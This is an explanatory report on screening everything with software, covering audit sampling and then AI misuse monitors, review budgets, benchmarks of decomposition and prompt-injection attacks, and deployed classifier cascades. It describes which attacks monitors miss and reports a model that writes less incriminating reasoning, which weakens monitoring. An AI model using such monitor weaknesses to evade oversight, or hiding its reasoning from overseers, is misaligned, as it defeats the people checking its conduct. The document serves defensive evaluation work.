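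The proposals for ISA 330 would let auditors test fewer transactions in some areas. Auditors currently have to perform substantive procedures, which test the amounts themselves for misstatements, on every material type of transaction and balance, even when the risk is low. The IAASB proposes to drop this requirement and, in limited circumstances, let auditors rely entirely on tests of the company's controls. They could do so only if the risk was neither significant nor near the top of the scale and the controls reduced it to an acceptably low level. At the end, auditors would also have to evaluate whether all this work had produced enough evidence.

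The AUASB summary does not address whether testing every item is enough, or whether auditors may sample the resulting flags. The IAASB had assigned the problem of outliers and exceptions to this project, so it may provide some guidance on them, most likely in a proposed appendix to ISA 500 on using technological tools. But the board has chosen standards based on principles over rules for particular technologies, so a general yes or no to either question seems unlikely. A small change to the definition of substantive procedures would leave room for new methods. These procedures would "include" the two existing kinds, tests of details and analytical procedures, instead of consisting only of them.

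The IAASB has also considered whether technology changes what people expect from an audit. Auditors would still aim for reasonable assurance, but investors who know that software can read every transaction may expect them to find more. The IAASB gives this question a low priority and plans only to gather more information. The question could become more urgent after a large fraud in which the software flagged the false entries and nobody followed them up.

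### False alarms and the fear of inspectors

Rules can require auditors to investigate flags, but how carefully they do so may depend on how many earlier flags were false. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2023) studied how false positives and consistent rewards for scepticism affect auditors' willingness to act on their suspicions. They call the two effects countervailing in their subtitle, so false alarms presumably make auditors less willing to pursue a flag and rewards make them more willing.

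How managers reward auditors could matter a lot when most flags are false. If 1 flag in 50 is a real problem and a manager praises only the investigations that find something, an auditor who investigates every flag properly will get no praise for 49 of every 50 investigations, and the hours spent on those 49 will count against the audit's budget. A manager who also gives credit for well-founded investigations that find nothing would reduce the pressure to dismiss flags quickly.

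In the SEC notice, the PCAOB warns that such experiments rely on hypothetical choices that participants report themselves, so the results may not apply to real audits. An auditor in an experiment has no deadline and no client waiting for an answer. Still, an effect of this kind would be consistent with the studies Axelsson cited on machine operators' trust in alarms.

Auditors also worry about how inspectors will judge their use of software. The PCAOB's research review cites several surveys on this. Austin, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) found US auditors cautious about analytics because there was little explicit regulation. In Norway, Eilifsen, Kinserdal and colleagues (2020) found that firms did not require advanced tools, partly because they were unsure what regulators would think of the evidence, though auditors there tended to agree that the standards allowed such tools. In a 2016 survey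 by CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, respondents did not often name regulation as an obstacle.

These surveys mostly predate the new rules and guidance, and they record what auditors think inspectors will do, not what inspectors actually do. But if the fear is common, it helps explain why firms pressed the PCAOB for definite answers. Inspectors have for decades accepted testing a sample of 60 items, but an auditor who tests a million items and then checks a sample of the flagged ones has to defend each decision.

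### Hours saved and hours added

Full-population testing saves time if software replaces manual work, but adds time if people have to prepare data and investigate flags that a sample would not have produced. The PCAOB considered both effects but found too little data to quantify them, so its analysis in the SEC notice is mostly qualitative. It suggested that firms might use software to gather the same evidence in fewer staff hours, which would help those that have trouble recruiting accountants.

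Some commenters disagreed. Companies' data often arrives in a form the software cannot use, and someone has to convert it. Firms pay for licences, training and specialists, and may have to pay again when a tool becomes obsolete. One commenter said that interpreting the flags takes skilled staff, so the software might increase the cost of an audit.

By a rough calculation, a full test can take longer than a sample even if it flags very few items. At the 15 minutes per document that Vasudevan and Natarajan assumed, a sample of 60 takes 15 hours. If the auditor instead tests a million items and spends five hours preparing the data, ten hours remain, enough to investigate 40 flags. The full test therefore saves time only if it flags fewer than 1 item in 25,000. Investigating the retailer's 400 exceptions would take 100 hours, although the auditor could investigate only a sample of them.

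The full test can still be a good choice, because the extra hours produce evidence that the sample could not. But firms should be wary of promises of both better evidence and lower costs. The hours may move from one kind of work to another. Kend and Nguyen (2020) found that analysing large data sets reduced the time Australian auditors spent on manual tasks and left more for critical thinking and important judgements. The PCAOB cites research suggesting that most companies would prefer lower fees when their auditor uses analytics more.

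The tools in these discussions were also fairly simple. The US members of six global audit networks reported having an average of about 13 data analysis tools each in 2018 and about 18 in 2023. Ninety percent of the 2023 tools displayed, summarised, tabulated or modelled data, and fewer than 7 percent used AI, blockchain or software robots. AI has improved a lot since then and could take over some of the investigation, for example by reading the contract behind each flagged sale, but someone would have to check its work for errors too.

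## Tests of AI monitors when people can review only a few cases

Auditors often don't know how many items their software will flag until they run it. Researchers who test AI monitors can instead start by deciding how many false alarms people could review, then measure how many bad items the monitor catches within that limit.

### The audit budget as a limit on false alarms

Most monitors give each item a suspicion score, and people review the items that score at or above a threshold. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, treat the choice of threshold as an optimisation problem. In its simplest form, the best threshold θ is the one that solves:

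maximise P(score ≥ θ | bad), subject to P(score ≥ θ | harmless) ≤ α

The first probability is the catch rate, the second is the false-positive rate, and α is the limit. Both rates rise as the threshold falls, so the best threshold is the lowest one that keeps the false-positive rate within the limit. A company with a limit of 1 percent could score 10,000 conversations it knows are harmless and set the threshold so that 100 of them score at or above it.

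The audit budget here is a share of harmless items, not of all items. This lets a company set the threshold without examples of misuse or knowing how common misuse is. If misuse is rare, almost all flags are false alarms, so the limit also roughly caps the total number of items people review. During a wave of attacks, the total can be much higher.

Research on AI control looks for ways to use AI agents safely even if they are trying to cause harm. It similarly assumes that people can review only a small, fixed share of an agent's work, which was 2 percent in one early setup.

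### What random review would catch

People who review a random 2 percent of items will find, on average, 2 percent of the bad ones. In general, reviewing a random share b of items catches an average share b of the bad ones, whatever the base rate. To be worth running, a monitor has to help reviewers catch a larger share than this on the same review budget.

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money. One detector caught 26 percent of the fraud when review was limited to 1 percent of cases, 44 percent when the limit was 5 or 10 percent, and 69 percent when it was 20 percent. It caught 26 times as much fraud as random review would at the 1 percent limit, but only about 3.5 times as much at 20 percent. A catch rate therefore means little without the share of cases reviewed.

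The share of bad items among those that nobody reviews may look like a second measure of success, but *Auditing the Judge* (2026) shows that it follows from the catch rate. If p is the base rate, R the catch rate and b the share of all items reviewed, then:

share of unreviewed items that are bad = p × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are bad and people can review 500. If a monitor selects the 500 and they include 60 percent of the bad conversations, 40 bad ones remain among the other 9,500, or 0.42 percent. Selecting the 500 at random would leave about 95, or 1 percent, the same rate as in the full set.

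### Why F1 and benchmark precision mislead

Many studies summarise a grader with an F1 score, which combines precision and the catch rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

Like precision, F1 falls when bad items are rarer. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a classifier catches 68 percent of positives and wrongly flags 4 percent of negatives. With those rates unchanged, its F1 falls from 79.1 percent when half the cases are positive to 55.7 percent when 5 percent are.

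Benchmarks usually contain a far higher proportion of harmful items than real traffic, because researchers need enough of them to study. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a detector with an average precision of 95.5 percent on two datasets in which most or all items were positive, but 18.3 percent on a third in which about a tenth were.

F1 can also favour the wrong monitor. Suppose one monitor catches 95 percent of bad items and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones, while a second catches 60 percent and wrongly flags 0.1 percent. On a benchmark that is half bad, the first has an F1 of 93 percent and the second 75 percent. If only 1 item in 1,000 is bad, the first has an F1 of 2 percent and the second 46 percent. A company that could review only 1 percent of harmless traffic could not use the first monitor at that threshold.

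*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out another weakness of F1: it ignores the harmless items a grader correctly passes. Those items are nearly all of the traffic on a live service.

### A benchmark of misused AI agents

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts in which an AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as email and web search. It covers two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it as if the user had written it.

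The benchmark has 1,164 harmful decomposition transcripts, half of them with unrelated harmless requests mixed in, and 583 harmless ones. In another 1,881 transcripts, the agent obeys an injected instruction, and in 947 it ignores one. In the remaining 1,644, the agent starts a decomposed task and then refuses to continue. The attacks and tasks came from earlier datasets, but Google's Gemma 4 model wrote nearly everything else, including the results of the agent's tool calls.

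Of the 17 monitor configurations, 14 were prompts for a general language model and three used ready-made safety classifiers. The prompted monitors scored messages for suspicion as the conversation went on. They typically used a scale from 1 to 10 and averaged five answers for each score. The first message to reach the threshold counted as the flag. The budget allowed false alarms on at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts.

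The table gives results for four of the prompts, with Gemma 4 as the monitor. A flag is in time if it falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completes the attacker's goal.

| What the monitor reads and scores | Decomposition: caught | Decomposition: flagged in time | Injection: caught | Injection: flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
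| The whole conversation, scored for harmful intent | 96% | 17% | No threshold within budget | – |
| The whole conversation, scored for the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | Over 99% | 95% |
| Quotes that a first model picks out as suspicious | 93% | 50% | Over 99% | 90% |

Random review would catch 10 percent, so most of these catch rates are impressive. But a 10 percent budget is generous. On a service with ten million harmless conversations a day, it would allow up to a million false alarms.

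The transcripts may also be easier to grade than real ones, because a single model wrote them and real attackers can adapt to a service's monitor.

### Judging the agent's actions instead of the conversation

The second and third monitors in the table read the same text, but one scores the intent behind the whole conversation and the other scores what the agent has just done. They catch almost the same share of decomposition attacks. On injection attacks, the intent monitor scores a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one only 52 percent of the time, close to chance, while the action monitor does so 98.5 percent of the time.

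The gap comes from the harmless transcripts, all 947 of which contain an injected instruction that the agent ignored. A monitor that looks at actions can tell whether the agent obeyed, but one that looks for harmful content finds the instruction in either case.

Changing the question helped other monitors too. When asked for the probability that the user's messages and the tool results were malicious, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 caught 25 percent of injection attacks. It caught 99 percent when it was also shown the agent's messages and asked about the agent's latest action. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was much less useful. It made Qwen3.6 write 38 to 113 times as much text and slightly worsened its ranking of decomposition attacks.

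Llama Guard 4, a ready-made classifier, caught 83 percent of decomposition attacks but only 49 percent of injection attacks. Qwen3Guard, another ready-made classifier, caught 69 percent and 24 percent. Both sort text into categories of harmful content, none of which covers an agent that follows instructions its user never gave. Giving Llama Guard 4 the benchmark's list of forbidden behaviour raised its catch rate on injection attacks only to 52 percent.

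The size of the gap probably depends on which harmless cases the benchmark includes. On most services, few harmless conversations would contain an injected instruction, so a content monitor might easily stay within the budget. It would flag failed attacks as well as successful ones, which some security teams would want. But the benchmark does show that reviewers can't use such a monitor to tell which attacks worked.

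Transcripts in which the agent refuses create a similar problem for both approaches. In one set, the agent refuses just before what would have been its first harmful step, so Pramod and colleagues count these transcripts as harmless. With most of the underlying models, the monitors that score actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of them, always for something earlier in the conversation. The monitor that scores intent flagged 82 to 99 percent with nine of the ten models tested. It often gave the refusal a score above 8 out of 10, apparently because the agent's explanation mentioned the harm it was refusing to do.

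The thresholds were set on ordinary harmless transcripts, where the false-positive rate was at most 10 percent. If a service's agents refuse many harmful requests, its reviewers could spend much of their time on conversations in which the agent behaved well.

### Flags that come too early

In one 72-message decomposition transcript, the user asks the agent to research a company's staff website, write an email asking employees for their passwords, and create an email account. The agent drafts the email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It later logs in with a stolen password, and at message 68 it sends financial data to the attacker. A flag between messages 25 and 68 is in time, but one at message 14 is too early because the draft harms nobody until someone sends it.

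Nearly all badly timed flags are early. The timing figures in the table above are optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best timing on the test data. When they fixed the threshold in advance from 58 other harmless transcripts, the monitor that scores the agent's latest action flagged 21 percent of decomposition attacks on time, 74 percent too early and less than 1 percent too late, and missed the remaining 4 percent. Its false-positive rate was 13 percent, above the limit, because 58 transcripts are too few to set a threshold precisely.

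The early flags were mostly reasonable. Of the 21 that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 marked preparation, such as drafting the email or searching for someone's login details. Two marked steps that were already harmful, so the labels were a little late, and one was a mistake. The labels are also uncertain because a language model produced them. When a second model labelled 40 of the transcripts, it marked the same message in 27.

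How much a flag's timing matters depends on what happens after it. If people read flagged conversations the next day, an early flag leads them to the same conversation as a well-timed one, and the catch rate is the better measure. If a flag pauses the agent until someone has looked, a late flag may come after the data is gone, while an early one gives the reviewer only a draft email to judge, which they might well approve.

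### Tied scores

A threshold can meet a budget only if the scores separate items finely enough. Suppose a monitor gives its top score, 10 out of 10, to 5 percent of harmless items and 60 percent of bad ones. A threshold of 10 flags 5 percent of harmless items, and any higher threshold flags nothing, so no threshold that flags anything can meet a budget of 1 percent.

Reviewing a random fifth of the tied items meets the budget, because a fifth of 5 percent is 1 percent, but it cuts the catch rate from 60 to 12 percent. This is still 12 times what reviewing the same number of items chosen at random from all traffic would catch, so the monitor remains useful.

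Within the tied group, the catch rate rises in a straight line with the budget. Reviewing two-fifths of the group would catch 24 percent of bad items, and reviewing three-fifths would catch 36 percent. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which also breaks ties at random, warns that the sampling produces this straight line. Good results at several budgets along the line are not separate evidence that the monitor works.

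Ties are common in the misuse benchmark. The monitor that scores intent gave the top score to 63 percent of harmless injection transcripts, so the table shows no threshold for it. Pairing Gemma's three main monitors with the two kinds of attack gives six combinations, and five of them had no usable threshold at a budget of 2 percent. The benchmark's high catch rates are therefore weak evidence of how useful these monitors would be to a company with a budget that small.

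*Agentic Commerce Bench* reports the same problem with a detector meant to block at most 1 percent of legitimate sessions. So many of these sessions had the highest risk score that the only threshold certain to stay within the limit would have blocked nothing. The researchers allowed the detector to exceed the limit, and in three runs it blocked 0.9, 1.9 and 1.5 percent of legitimate sessions.

Ties can also leave part of a review budget unused. In the misuse benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each message one whole-number score. When it scored intent, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14 percent of harmless decomposition transcripts and a threshold of 10 flagged none. With a 10 percent budget, the threshold had to be 10, and the monitor caught 55 percent of attacks. Reviewing every transcript that scored 10, plus a random sample of about 70 percent of those whose highest score was 9, would have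 used the whole budget and probably caught more.

Finer scores can prevent some ties. Averaging five answers lets a monitor give a score of 9.4 or 9.8 instead of 9 or 10, but it doesn't help if the model answers 10 every time. A monitor can also use the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe" as its score, as the researchers did with the ready-made classifiers.

### Web attacks that the screening model has not seen

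Tests of small review budgets need many harmless items. With 10,000 of them, the threshold for a 0.1 percent budget depends on the ten highest scores. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) used about 73,000 harmless web requests to set its thresholds and another 74,000 to test them.

One paper studied security systems with two stages. A fast model checks every request to a website and escalates suspicious ones to a slower stage, which may be a person or a larger model. Requests that the fast model doesn't escalate get no further review. The budget is the share of harmless requests that the fast model may escalate.

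The harmless requests came from recordings of people using 692 real websites. The researchers created attacks by replacing one value in a harmless request with a known piece of attack code. They used seven types of attack. In each test, they left one type out of the data used to train the fast model and set its thresholds, to imitate an attack the company had not seen before.

The table gives the share of held-out attacks escalated, from the attack type with the lowest share to the one with the highest. Jev, from TypeSafe, and Clef, from Cloudflare, are commercial models that return a probability for a yes-or-no question and had no training on this task. ModernBERT is a small language model that the researchers trained on the other six attack types. The Core Rule Set is a widely used collection of hand-written rules.

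| Fast stage | 5% budget | 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 98–100% | 82–97% |
| Clef | 98–100% | 68–91% |
| ModernBERT | 56–100% | 6–100% |
| Core Rule Set | 81–100% | 46–100% |
| Random review | 5% | 0.1% |

At a budget of 1 percent, Jev still escalated at least 97 percent of every attack type.

ModernBERT's lowest figures are for path traversal, in which an attacker asks a website for files outside the folder it is meant to share. When trained on other path traversal attacks, ModernBERT escalated 99.8 percent of the ones in the test at the 5 percent budget. With none in training, it escalated about 55 percent at that budget and 35 percent at a 1 percent budget. Across ten training runs on the same data, the result at the 5 percent budget ranged from 50 to 81 percent. The 0.1 percent column uses the best of those runs, which escalated only 6 percent at that budget.

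Only the smaller budgets are realistic for human reviewers. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, and 1 in 1,000 is a path traversal attack. At a 5 percent budget, Jev would escalate about 500,000 harmless requests and 9,900 attacks. At one minute per request, reviewing them would take more than 1,000 full-time staff. At 0.1 percent, Jev would escalate about 10,000 harmless requests and 8,200 attacks, enough work for about 38 people. Nearly half of those escalated requests would be attacks, which the budget doesn't count.

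Kisielewicz and colleagues break ties with a fixed rule based on each request's text, so that the system always escalates exactly as many requests as its budget allows. This can lower the catch rate for attacks that all get the same score. The Core Rule Set scores requests by adding up whole-number points, and most attacks on Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in widely used logging software, score exactly 5 when they arrive in a request's header. At the 5 percent budget, the threshold was a score of 5, and the system escalated only about two-thirds of these attacks. With its standard settings, the rule set blocks all of them, but it also blocks 8 percent of harmless requests.

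A threshold set to escalate a fixed share of one kind of harmless traffic may escalate a different share of another kind. The researchers took 62 real exploit requests and replaced the attack in each with an ordinary value, such as a search term. The resulting requests were harmless but looked like the work of automated scanning tools. Jev escalated 37 percent of them and Clef 27 percent, at thresholds that should have escalated 5 percent. On an older set of artificial web traffic, Jev gave most harmless requests a high probability of being attacks. A threshold high enough to escalate only 5 percent of those harmless requests caught only 10 percent of one attack type.

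The results for Jev and Clef may also be inflated, because the seven attack types are public and could have been in their training data. A fairer test used nine exploits for flaws made public after Jev's release. Jev escalated all nine, which is encouraging, but nine cases are too few to show with confidence that its catch rate is much above two-thirds.

### Repairing a classifier after attacks change

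A threshold that works now may stop working when users or attackers change their behaviour. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested whether a few hundred new labels are enough to repair a safety classifier. GPT-5-Nano, a language model, provided the labels in place of human reviewers and agreed with existing human labels on 93 percent of this data.

The classifier was Llama-Guard-3, which marks each exchange with a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Sandoval and Topcu left it unchanged and added two small statistical models, called probes, that use its internal state to estimate whether its verdict is wrong. One probe checks safe verdicts and the other checks unsafe ones. If the probe estimates that an error is more likely than not, the system reverses the verdict.

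The repair works as follows:

1. The system tracks how often the probes report doubtful verdicts and raises an alarm if the rate climbs. This needs no new labels.
2. After an alarm, reviewers label 300 recent items, and the system refits the probes on them.
3. Another 300 labelled items test the result. The repair passes if the catch rate and the share of harmless items blocked are each no more than five percentage points worse than before the change.
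4. If the repair fails, reviewers label another 300 items and the system tries again, up to four attempts in all. After that, engineers have to retrain the classifier itself.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 changes by gradually adding exchanges from one of ten categories of harm that the probes had not seen. The repair passed in 79 of the 100 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median episode used 600 labels, and none used more than 1,500.

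A system counted as "repaired" if it met the standard, whether or not it had improved. In the 79 successful episodes, the catch rate rose in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. Many of these systems may have been within the five-point tolerance before anyone refitted the probes.

The test in step 3 is also noisy. With 300 items, the measured catch rate has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the tolerance. In one episode, the test set contained 47 bad items, so each one moved the catch rate by about 2 points. The refitted system failed on that set and passed on a larger set of 2,820. When the researchers repeated all 100 episodes with different labels and no limit except the supply of data, 87 passed, but three that had passed the first time failed.

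More labels did little for the 13 that still failed, though some used more than 3,700. The median change in their catch rate between the first 300 labels and the last was zero. Labelling can apparently fix only errors that the probes can detect in the classifier's internal state.

The method also relies on harm being common. In a separate test of the alarm, the new category typically made up 11.5 percent of traffic before the alarm went off, and the alarm went off falsely in 14 of 90 runs with no change. In the episode described above, about one item in six was bad. If 1 in 1,000 were bad, a random sample of 300 labeled items would have only about a one in four chance of including even one bad item, and one is far too few to refit the probes or measure the catch rate.

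In five further tests, Sandoval and Topcu introduced several categories of harm one after another, and the system updated its baseline for normal traffic after each repair. Two of the tests ended when a new category did not set off the alarm, so nobody labelled any traffic or could tell how much harm was getting through. A company could guard against this by also labelling a random sample of traffic at regular intervals, although a sample of a few hundred would reveal only fairly common problems.

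## What live AI services report about screening all traffic

AI companies have published some results from graders that run on real users' traffic. Most of these systems are cascades, in which a grader that uses little compute screens every item and passes suspicious ones to a grader that uses more.

### How a cascade works

A two-stage cascade handles each item as follows:

1. A cheap grader scores the item.
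2. If the score is below a threshold, the item passes and no other grader reads it.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, a more accurate and more expensive grader reads the item too.
4. The service flags or blocks the item only if the second grader also finds it suspicious.

The average cost per item is:

cost of first grader + share escalated × cost of second grader

Suppose the first grader costs a third as much as the second and escalates 10 percent of items. The cascade then costs 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times as much as running the second grader on everything. About 77 percent of that is the cost of the first grader, so the best way to save more is to make the first grader cheaper. If it costs almost nothing and escalates 5.5 percent of items, the total falls to about 0.055, an eighth of what it was. (These are figures from one of Anthropic's systems, described below.)

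Escalating a harmless item uses some computing time but doesn't bother the user, so the first grader can have a high false-positive rate. Its misses matter more, because the cascade can't catch bad items that the first grader misses.

The combined error rates depend on whether the two graders make the same mistakes. Suppose the first grader catches 95 percent of bad items and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. The second, the example grader from earlier sections, catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply, so the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent, of bad items and wrongly flags 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 percent, of harmless ones.

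Errors are rarely independent, because the same items tend to confuse both graders. A chemistry student's question about nerve agents may look dangerous to a small model and to a large one. If a and b are the two false-positive rates and ρ is the correlation between the graders' verdicts on harmless items, then:

combined false-positive rate = a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The same formula gives the combined catch rate if a and b are the two catch rates and ρ is the correlation on bad items. The table applies it to a million items, 100 of them bad.

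| Graders' errors | Catch rate | False-positive rate | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85.5% | 0.05% | 500 | 15% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 86.8% | 0.48% | 4,800 | 1.8% |
| Complete overlap | 90% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |

Even a weak correlation between the two graders' errors makes false alarms nearly ten times as common. If the errors overlap completely, the cascade gives the same results as the second grader alone, and its only advantage is that it costs less to run. Shared errors do slightly raise the catch rate, because a bad item escapes if either grader misses it, and fewer items escape when both graders miss the same ones.

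### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first system caused about 19 more refusals in 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

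*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. The older design had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's response. The team replaced both with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the response together with the prompt while Claude is still writing. This made the system harder to evade but used 50% more compute, so they turned it into a cascade and then replaced the first stage with a probe that reads Claude's internal state. Claude computes that state anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute.

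In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The score for an escalated exchange is a weighted average, 55 percent from the probe and 45 percent from the classifier. The team tested the system on a month of real traffic from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic.

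| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the older design still added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, the final system would add only about 0.8 percent. The cascade accounts for only part of the savings. Costs fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third rows, and an updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut them by a factor of three.

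The fall in refusals is less clear. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.05 percent, when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. They instead compare their 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, which gives an almost eightfold reduction. The final system also refused more traffic than either of the two designs before it.

The refusal rate also counts any correct refusals of real requests for help with weapons, so it isn't a false-positive rate. A rate of 0.05 percent would mean 5,000 refusals a day on a service with ten million daily exchanges. Anthropic hasn't published how many refusals were justified, and the system blocks exchanges without waiting for a person to read them.

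Refusal rates can also differ a lot between populations. The team set the thresholds of the older design and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the older design's refusal rate was nearly twice that of the exchange classifier.

The evidence on misses comes from people Anthropic recruited to try to get past the classifiers. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one serious vulnerability in the final system. This shows that the system is hard to break, but it isn't a miss rate, because a single vulnerability could let through many harmful requests if its discoverer shared it.

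In a separate test on about 7,000 saved exchanges from such attempts, roughly 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against the probe alone. Combining the probe with the small classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, and the scores in the probe pair were less correlated. This supports the idea that graders of different kinds share fewer errors. However, the team tuned each pair's weights on the same exchanges they used for the comparison, so the advantage may be smaller on new attacks.

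### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which applied probes to prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are difficult for any grader to identify because a request to attack a system can look very similar to a request to defend one.

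Their cascade has two thresholds. It passes prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only those in between to a second grader, a language model. Unlike the cascade in the table at the start of this section, it can flag an item that the second grader has not read.

The next table compares the errors of the probe they selected with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a grader.

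| Test prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks in short prompts, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts, missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another AI, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

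The probe does remarkably well for its running cost, which is less than a ten-thousandth of Flash's, but neither grader is good at detecting the last two kinds of attack. The two graders have different weaknesses, which makes a cascade worthwhile. One cascade had a lower overall error than running Flash on everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Flash reduced the error further, although these differences are small compared with the uncertainty.

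"Overall error" here is a weighted average in which a wrong flag on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Google DeepMind chose this weighting because real attacks are very rare and it wanted to flag almost no ordinary users. A company more worried about missed attacks would choose different thresholds and might prefer a different grader.

An error rate measured on one kind of traffic can also be far too low for another. An earlier type of probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 10 percent of attacks in short prompts and 88 percent of those in very long ones. Tested only on short prompts, it would have seemed about as good as Flash. Kramár and colleagues report error rates for their test sets but not for the probes now running in Gemini.

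### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety and testing, describes a two-stage system that screens all traffic to the model's reasoning versions for help with biological weapons. The first stage only checks whether the content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines whether the response falls into a forbidden category and whether the user may see it. The screening covers users' messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer.

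OpenAI had already tested both stages for an earlier product and did not repeat the tests for GPT-5.

| Stage | What it looks for | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Any biology | 96% | 74% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology | 84% | 65% |

If the errors were independent and both rates applied to the same items, the cascade would catch 0.96 × 0.84, or about 80 percent, of dangerous content. But the rates probably apply to different items. The 96 percent figure is for all biology, and a question about growing a virus may be easier to recognise as biology than a passing mention of vitamins. The 84 percent figure comes from a deliberately hard set that includes cases an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The cascade could therefore catch well over 80 percent of ordinary dangerous requests, but it could catch a smaller share of cleverly disguised ones.

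The precision figures are just as hard to apply to live traffic, because the card doesn't give the proportion of hard examples that were dangerous. If half were dangerous, a precision of 65 percent would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged about 46 percent of the harmless ones. If only a tenth were, the same precision would mean that it wrongly flagged about 5 percent.

At OpenAI, people are involved mainly in reviewing accounts. Automated systems and experts in biological threats look for users who are trying to create a weapon, and OpenAI bans those users. OpenAI has extended the same two-stage design to cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). An account that is flagged enough times goes through further automated analysis and sometimes human review.

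Reviewing accounts can make up for misses on single messages. If a monitor catches 80 percent of harmful messages and its errors are independent, a user who sends five has about a 0.03 percent chance of avoiding every flag. But if the user has found a disguise that always works, the monitor will miss all five. OpenAI expects people who want to cause severe harm to probe its models over weeks or months, which gives the monitors many chances to catch them, provided that the misses don't all have the same cause.

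Later cards describe broader screening but are less specific about its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes new classifiers that read the model's internal state and can stop an answer partway through. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for the largest GPT-5.6 model block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those for earlier models. This doesn't mean the catch rate rose tenfold, because if the older safeguards already stopped more than a tenth of harmful activity, a tenfold increase on the same traffic must include activity that is harmless or that OpenAI used to allow. OpenAI acknowledges that the new safeguards can get in the way of harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

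OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company added a monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself. The monitor covers every task in which Astra uses tools for outside users, reads the model's reasoning and actions in real time, and intervenes if it detects severe misbehaviour. OpenAI describes the computing power this takes only as "significant". The card also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. An unchanged monitor could therefore miss more misbehaviour after a company upgrades the model being monitored.

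### The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code

In its original default mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before running commands or changing files, and users accept about 93 percent of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

Claude Code can read and search files without a check by the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because version control lets the user inspect the changes. The classifier judges all other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might change the verdict.

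Both stages use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first stage gives a one-word answer and is told to block if in doubt. The second reasons step by step about the actions the first flagged. The two prompts are almost identical, so the second stage can reuse most of the first one's computation.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
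|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

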